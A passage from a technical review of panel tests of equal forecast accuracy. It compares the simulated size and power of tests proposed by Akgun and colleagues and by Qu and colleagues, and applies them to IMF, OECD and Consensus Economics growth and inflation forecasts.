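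$\mu_i$ and $c_i$ are linked here, whereas the model for loss differentials treats expected differentials and loadings as unrelated. If both forecasters have the same noise variance in every country, the overall null can hold only if the $c_i$ average zero. The factor then cancels from the pooled mean exactly when the null is true, which is the case that Akgun and colleagues exclude. The pooled test can handle this because it estimates the variance from the yearly averages. The factor-based version would have to rely on its noise estimate, which omits any covariance between countries.

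## How the panel tests perform in simulations and on real forecasts

The theory behind the panel tests applies to large samples, but a typical comparison of two institutions covers 20 or 30 years. Two simulation studies, one by Akgun and colleagues and one by Qu and colleagues, measure how often the tests reject a true null in panels of realistic size. Each group designed its study around the tests it had proposed. All simulated rejection rates below are for tests at the 5 per cent level.

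### Panels without correlation over time

Akgun and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial panels for each combination of sizes, from 10 to 100 units and 10 to 100 periods. In their spatial design, the units lie on a grid and each unit's forecast errors depend partly on those of its neighbours. In their factor design, the loss differentials contain spatial noise and two common factors with loadings scattered around 1, so two units' differentials have an average correlation of about 0.6. Neither design has correlation over time, and the tests include no autocovariances, so the simulations do not show how well the tests estimate a long-run variance.

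The table gives the percentage of panels in which each test rejected a true overall null with 100 units.

| Overall test | Spatial, $T=10$ | Spatial, $T=30$ | Spatial, $T=100$ | Factors, $T=10$ | Factors, $T=30$ | Factors, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes independent units | 13.5 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| Uses distances between units | 8.4 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
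| Uses a subset of units | 13.4 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Pooled test | 10.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Estimates the factors | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Ignoring spatial dependence roughly doubles the size of the test, whatever the dimensions of the panel. Ignoring common factors is much worse, with a rejection rate of about 45 per cent for 10 units and 80 per cent for 100, and longer time series do not reduce it. Knowing the distances between units helps little with common factors, because a common shock affects distant units too.

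The factor-based test performs well only when the data contain factors. In the spatial design, the criterion for the number of factors correctly selects zero once the panel is large. The test then treats the units as independent, so its rejection rates at 30 and 100 periods equal those in the first row.

The pooled test, which applies Diebold and Mariano's test to the averages across units, is close to its nominal size in both designs except when there are very few periods. At $T=10$, the simulated rejection rates range from 8.3 to 10.9 per cent. Almost all of the excess comes from using 1.96 as the threshold. With ten independent normal averages, the correct reference distribution is a $t$ with nine degrees of freedom, and a researcher who uses 1.96 will reject a true null 9.6 per cent of the time.

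Akgun and colleagues find that their small-sample version, which uses the $t$ distribution, rejects a true null at the right rate in panels of every size, but has somewhat less power. The rejection rate stays right when half the units have heavy-tailed noise. But the common factors in this check are still normal, so it does not cover heavy-tailed factors, which are the case that matters under strong dependence.

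The chi-square test for two groups has a similar problem with its threshold. With ten periods, the version that allows any dependence rejected a true null 14 to 17 per cent of the time, and an exact calculation for normal data gives 15 per cent. With 100 periods, the rate fell to 5 to 7 per cent.

The factor-based version of the group test did not improve in the same way. With 50 units, 100 periods and the correct number of factors, it still rejected 14 per cent of the time. This version does not account for correlation between neighbours, which matters when the groups have similar loadings. With 100 units the rate was only 5.4 per cent, but this may be an accident of the design. The grid is then 50 units long and two wide, so the two groups probably form adjacent columns, and correlation between neighbours in opposite groups makes the difference between the groups less variable.

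### Persistent errors and shocks to groups

Qu and colleagues simulated longer panels, with 50 or 100 units and between 50 and 1,000 periods. They generated 1,000 panels for each case, so a rejection rate near 5 per cent has a simulation error of about 0.7 percentage points. Some designs have independent units with persistent forecast errors. Others have shocks that affect every unit in a group, with or without a global shock. Qu and colleagues also included both designs by Akgun and colleagues.

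The table shows how often each test rejects a true null hypothesis with 100 units, 50 periods and five clusters. The time-block test is a $t$-test on the averages of five blocks of ten periods, and the group test is a $t$-test on the averages of five groups of units. The chi-square test is the version that allows any dependence. In the third to fifth designs, the shocks and the noise have an autocorrelation of 0.5.

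| Design | Assumes independent units | Pooled | Time blocks | Groups | Groups, decorrelated | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent units, error autocorrelation 0.5 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 30.5 |
| Independent units, error autocorrelation 0.8 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 72.1 |
| Group shocks | 74.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 23.4 |
| Group and global shocks | 85.4 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 23.9 |
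| The same shocks for both forecasters | 10.4 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 25.8 |
| Spatial, no autocorrelation | 11.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Two factors, no autocorrelation | 80.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 79.4 | 5.0 | 11.7 |

The second row isolates the error from estimating the long-run variance. Its units are independent, but the test that correctly assumes independence still rejects a true null 27 per cent of the time, and the pooled test does no better. Qu and colleagues conclude that serial correlation seriously distorts the tests of Akgun and colleagues. But the pooled statistic is also Qu and colleagues' own panel Diebold-Mariano statistic, so the criticism applies equally to it.

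If normal errors have an autocorrelation of 0.8, their squares have an autocorrelation of $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and the long-run variance of the loss differential is about 4.6 times its ordinary variance. With 50 periods, the simulations use a Newey-West bandwidth of $50^{1/3} \approx 3.7$. Even with the true autocovariances, the weights at this bandwidth would capture only about half of the long-run variance, which would raise the test's size to about 15 per cent. Errors in estimating the autocovariances account for the rest of the size distortion.

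The fourth row adds the error from ignoring dependence between units, which raises the rejection rate from 10 to 85 per cent. The size of the panel affects the two errors differently. With 1,000 periods, the pooled test's rejection rate in the second design falls from 28 to 13 per cent, while the test that assumes independence still rejects 85 per cent of the time in the fourth design. Increasing the number of units from 50 to 100 raises that test's rejection rate from 69 to 85 per cent and hardly affects the pooled test.

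Averaging over units leaves a single series, so better methods for single series should reduce the pooled test's false rejections. With 100 periods and persistent errors, the pooled test rejected a true null 24 to 26 per cent of the time. In simulations by Coroneo and Iacone, fixed smoothing with four cycles kept that rate below 8 per cent for single series of the same length and similar persistence, but neither panel study tried it.

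When both forecasters face the same shocks, ignoring dependence between units does no harm, because the squared shocks cancel. Autocorrelation causes the remaining excess of about 5 points.

The time-block $t$-test has the most reliable size, but it needs long blocks if the errors are persistent. With ten blocks of five periods and an error autocorrelation of 0.8, it rejected a true null 11 to 12 per cent of the time. The correlation between neighbouring blocks is about 0.28 with blocks of five periods, compared with 0.13 with blocks of ten.

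Qu and colleagues describe the randomization test on time blocks as mildly oversized. With five blocks, it rejects 6.4 per cent of the time on average across all panel sizes in the two-factor design. Leaving out ties would by itself give a rate of 6.25 per cent, so the excess has little to do with the data.

A global shock raises the group $t$-test's rejection rate to between 14 and 18 per cent with five groups and to almost 30 per cent with ten. In the two-factor design, the test rejects a true null most of the time. Akgun and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulations of this test. Decorrelating the groups returns the rejection rate to its nominal level in every design, though no design has a common shock that is more persistent than the rest.

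The chi-square test performs badly because it relies on an estimated matrix. Even with normal data, no autocorrelation and no autocovariances to estimate, it would reject about 10 per cent of true nulls with five groups and 19 per cent with ten at 50 periods. In simulations with an error autocorrelation of 0.8 and ten groups, it rejected 97 per cent of true nulls at 50 periods and 37 per cent at 1,000. Thresholds from an $F$ distribution, which Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues adopted in their later paper, should remove much of the distortion caused by noise in the estimated matrix, but they cannot correct a bandwidth that is too short.

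### Power

How much extra units help depends on how the units are related. Akgun and colleagues made one forecaster's error variance 20 per cent higher in the spatial design, and gave every unit the same nonzero expected differential in the factor design. The table shows how often the pooled test detected these differences.

| Panel | Spatial design, % | Factor design, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, 10 periods | 16.5 | 74.5 |
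| 100 units, 10 periods | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| 10 units, 30 periods | 25.4 | 99.0 |

The effect of a larger panel can be compared between the two columns, although the differences in accuracy cannot. Increasing the number of units tenfold quadruples the power under spatial dependence but adds less than 5 percentage points under common factors. Tripling the number of periods brings power under common factors close to 100%.

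A test that allows for more dependence than exists loses some power, though less than the raw differences in detection rates. In the spatial design with 10 units and 100 periods, the test that used the correct distances detected the difference 71 per cent of the time, the pooled test 64 per cent and the factor-based test 57 per cent. But the same tests rejected true nulls 8.7, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the time, so part of the apparent advantage comes from rejecting too often. With 100 units and 20 periods, the first two tests detected the difference 94 and 92 per cent of the time. When the data did contain factors, modelling them brought no benefit, and the power of the factor-based overall test stayed within one percentage point of the pooled test's.

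Akgun and colleagues also report that the group $t$-test has very low power compared with their own tests. But they compare the tests using two groups, the hardest case for the group $t$-test because its threshold for rejection is then very high. Their criticism is better supported when each forecast is more accurate in part of the panel and these advantages cancel out. The power of the group $t$-test then approaches zero as the panel grows, while the chi-square test detects the difference.

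Qu and colleagues chose alternatives that suit their tests. One forecaster has the same bias in every unit and period, so its disadvantage doesn't cancel across units or over time. With 100 units and 50 periods, the time-block tests had slightly more power than the group tests, and a test on a single period had much less. Decorrelation could reduce power, and stronger autocorrelation lowered the power of all the tests. Qu and colleagues left out the tests of Akgun and colleagues because those rejected too many true nulls. Adjusting the thresholds to equalize the sizes would have allowed a fair comparison, but neither study did this, so we do not know how much less power the time-block test has than a pooled test of the correct size.

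### OECD and IMF growth forecasts

Akgun and colleagues compared OECD and International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts of the following year's growth for 29 OECD countries from 1998 to 2016. The OECD published its forecasts in June and the IMF in April, so the OECD had slightly more recent information.

The IMF's and OECD's growth forecasts were almost equally accurate. In the 2022 version, Akgun and colleagues measured each institution's forecasts against its own figures for actual growth, and the OECD's mean squared error was lower by 0.049. In the published version, they used the IMF's figures for both, and the IMF's error was lower by 0.009. The test statistic in the 2022 version is −0.32 when the countries are assumed to be independent, and −0.21 for both the pooled and the factor-based tests. Under absolute loss, all three statistics are between 0.11 and 0.13.

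They also tested whether the IMF does relatively better in large economies, since earlier research had found that its forecasts are less biased for countries with higher GDP. The IMF was slightly more accurate in the G7 countries and the OECD slightly more accurate elsewhere, but the chi-square statistics were between 0.4 and 2.9, well below the critical value of 5.99.

In the 2022 version, the tests rejected equal accuracy only when an algorithm had grouped the countries by their average loss differentials. The chi-square statistics for these groups ranged from 7.5 to 18.0. These values are unremarkable, because sorting 29 countries this way would produce a statistic of about 18 even if the forecasts were equally accurate, assuming independent differentials with equal variance. In the published version, Akgun and colleagues report no rejection of either the overall or the clustered null.

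The selection criterion chose six factors for this panel, which is probably too many, because in the simulations with 30 units and 20 periods it chose four on average when there were two. Under squared loss, Turkey has a loading of −9.8 on the first factor, while no other country's loading exceeds 2.3 in absolute value. Turkey therefore accounts for 78 per cent of the variance that this factor explains, so the factor reflects the volatility of Turkey's economy more than a shock common to all 29 countries.

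### IMF inflation forecasts and a random walk

The second application by Akgun and colleagues compares the IMF's forecasts of next year's inflation with those of a random walk. It covers 127 countries from 1991 to 2019 and leaves out five, including Brazil and Venezuela, that had hyperinflation. The table gives the 2022 version's overall statistics under absolute loss. A positive value means the IMF was less accurate.

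| Period | Assumes independent countries | Pooled | Factor-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2019 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| 1991–2006 | 2.15 | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| 2009–2019 | −1.59 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Over the full period, the IMF's average absolute error was 0.45 percentage points larger than that of the random walk. This difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only in the test that assumes independence between countries. The result also depends on the loss function, since all three test statistics for the full period are 0.5 or less under squared loss.

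Akgun and colleagues find the strongest evidence against equal accuracy in the years before the financial crisis, where the pooled statistic is 2.02. But that period has only 16 yearly averages. The small-sample version of the test in their published paper would lower the statistic to 1.96 and raise the threshold to 2.13, so it would not reject equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level.

The tests for groups depend even more on these choices. For OECD and non-OECD countries over the full period, the chi-square statistic under absolute loss is 8.2 (p-value 2 per cent) if the test assumes the countries are independent, and 3.2 (20 per cent) if it allows any dependence between them. For G7, other OECD and non-OECD countries after the crisis, the version that allows any dependence gives 9.9 (2 per cent). However, this result uses three averages and only 11 years of data, and the exact p-value is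 about 14 per cent if the yearly averages are normal and uncorrelated over time.

### The IMF, Consensus Economics and a simple model

Qu and colleagues compared the IMF's forecasts with those of Consensus Economics, a London firm that surveys private forecasters, for about 85 countries between 1990 and 2019. Both sets include forecasts from April and October for the current year and the next.

For growth, they found no significant difference. The pooled statistics range from 0.00 to 0.98, and the tests on years, regions and decorrelated regions are also insignificant. For inflation, the conclusion depends on the test. The table gives the test statistics under squared loss, and positive values favour the IMF. The 5 per cent thresholds are 1.96 for the pooled test, about 2.05 for the $t$-test on yearly averages and 2.78 for the $t$-test on five regions.

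| Test | Next year, April | Next year, October | Current year, April | Current year, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2.08 | 1.83 | 3.66 | 2.79 |
| Yearly averages | 2.21 | 1.83 | 3.69 | 3.19 |
| Five regions | 1.05 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 1.40 |

The pooled and yearly tests clearly favour the IMF's forecasts for the current year. The regional test does not reject equal accuracy at any horizon, and after decorrelation its p-values range from 18 to 70 per cent.

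The results for individual regions explain the disagreement. For the October forecasts of current-year inflation, the pooled statistic is 3.3 in Latin America, 2.9 in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 2.6 in a group that combines developing Asia, the Middle East and Africa. It is −1.1 in advanced economies and −1.4 in emerging Europe. A $t$-test on five clusters can miss an advantage that exists in only three of them. Testing each region separately at the 1 per cent level, where the threshold is about 2.76 with 30 years of data, finds the IMF's advantage in Latin America and the Commonwealth of Independent States.

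The comparison with a simple autoregression shows that the regional test can fail to reject equal accuracy even when the IMF forecasts are more accurate in every region. For next year's inflation, the pooled statistics are about 6.6, and the six regional statistics range from 2.7 to 7.9, all in favour of the IMF. The regional $t$-statistic is only 1.98, below its threshold of 2.57, and decorrelation raises the p-value to over 40 per cent. Since the IMF is clearly ahead in each region, the low $t$-statistic must come from the unequal size of its advantage. Squared errors are much larger where inflation is high, and the resulting differences between regions count as noise in the $t$-test.

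The choice of test matters less when the growth forecasts are compared with the same autoregression. The October forecasts for the next year were significantly more accurate than the autoregression, with a pooled statistic of 2.45, and the regional tests give the same result. For the April forecasts, the pooled statistic is 1.45. The autoregression had an unfair advantage in these comparisons because it used the previous year's outcome before it was known.

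Qu and colleagues also tested whether the IMF's forecasts improve as the target year approaches. Growth forecasts improved little between April and October of the year before, with a pooled statistic of 0.56, and more at the next two revisions, with statistics of 1.88 and 2.17. Inflation forecasts improved significantly at all three revisions. A randomization test on the years before, during and after the financial crisis gave a p-value of zero for the first revision of the growth forecasts, but this is weak evidence because there are only three clusters. For inflation, they report p-values such as 0.07 and 0.03 from the same test, which their formula cannot produce, since with three clusters it gives only multiples of 0.25.

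### Choosing a test

Akgun and colleagues advise researchers to test for dependence between units, count the common factors, and test for autocorrelation, in that order, before choosing a statistic. The first two steps are rarely worthwhile for testing the overall null, because a distance-based test has only a few percentage points more power than the pooled test when units are weakly dependent. In a panel of 100 units, the distance-based test also rejects a true null more than half the time if the researcher has overlooked a common factor.

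The check for autocorrelation matters more, but Akgun and colleagues apply it to each unit's loss differentials rather than to the averages, where persistence is easier to detect.

| Panel and question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, 10 to 30 periods, no autocorrelation in the averages | $t$-test on the average for each period |
| Overall accuracy, 50 or more periods, moderate autocorrelation | Pooled test with fixed-smoothing thresholds |
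| Overall accuracy, 50 or more periods, strong autocorrelation | $t$-test on about five long blocks of periods |
| A few known groups, many more periods than groups | Chi-square test that allows any dependence, with $F$ thresholds |
| Nearly as many groups as periods, or more | Pooled test on each group, with a Bonferroni correction |
| A single period, many units | Cross-sectional test, if both forecasters react alike to common shocks |

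The number of units hardly affects these choices, because most of the tests use only averages over units.
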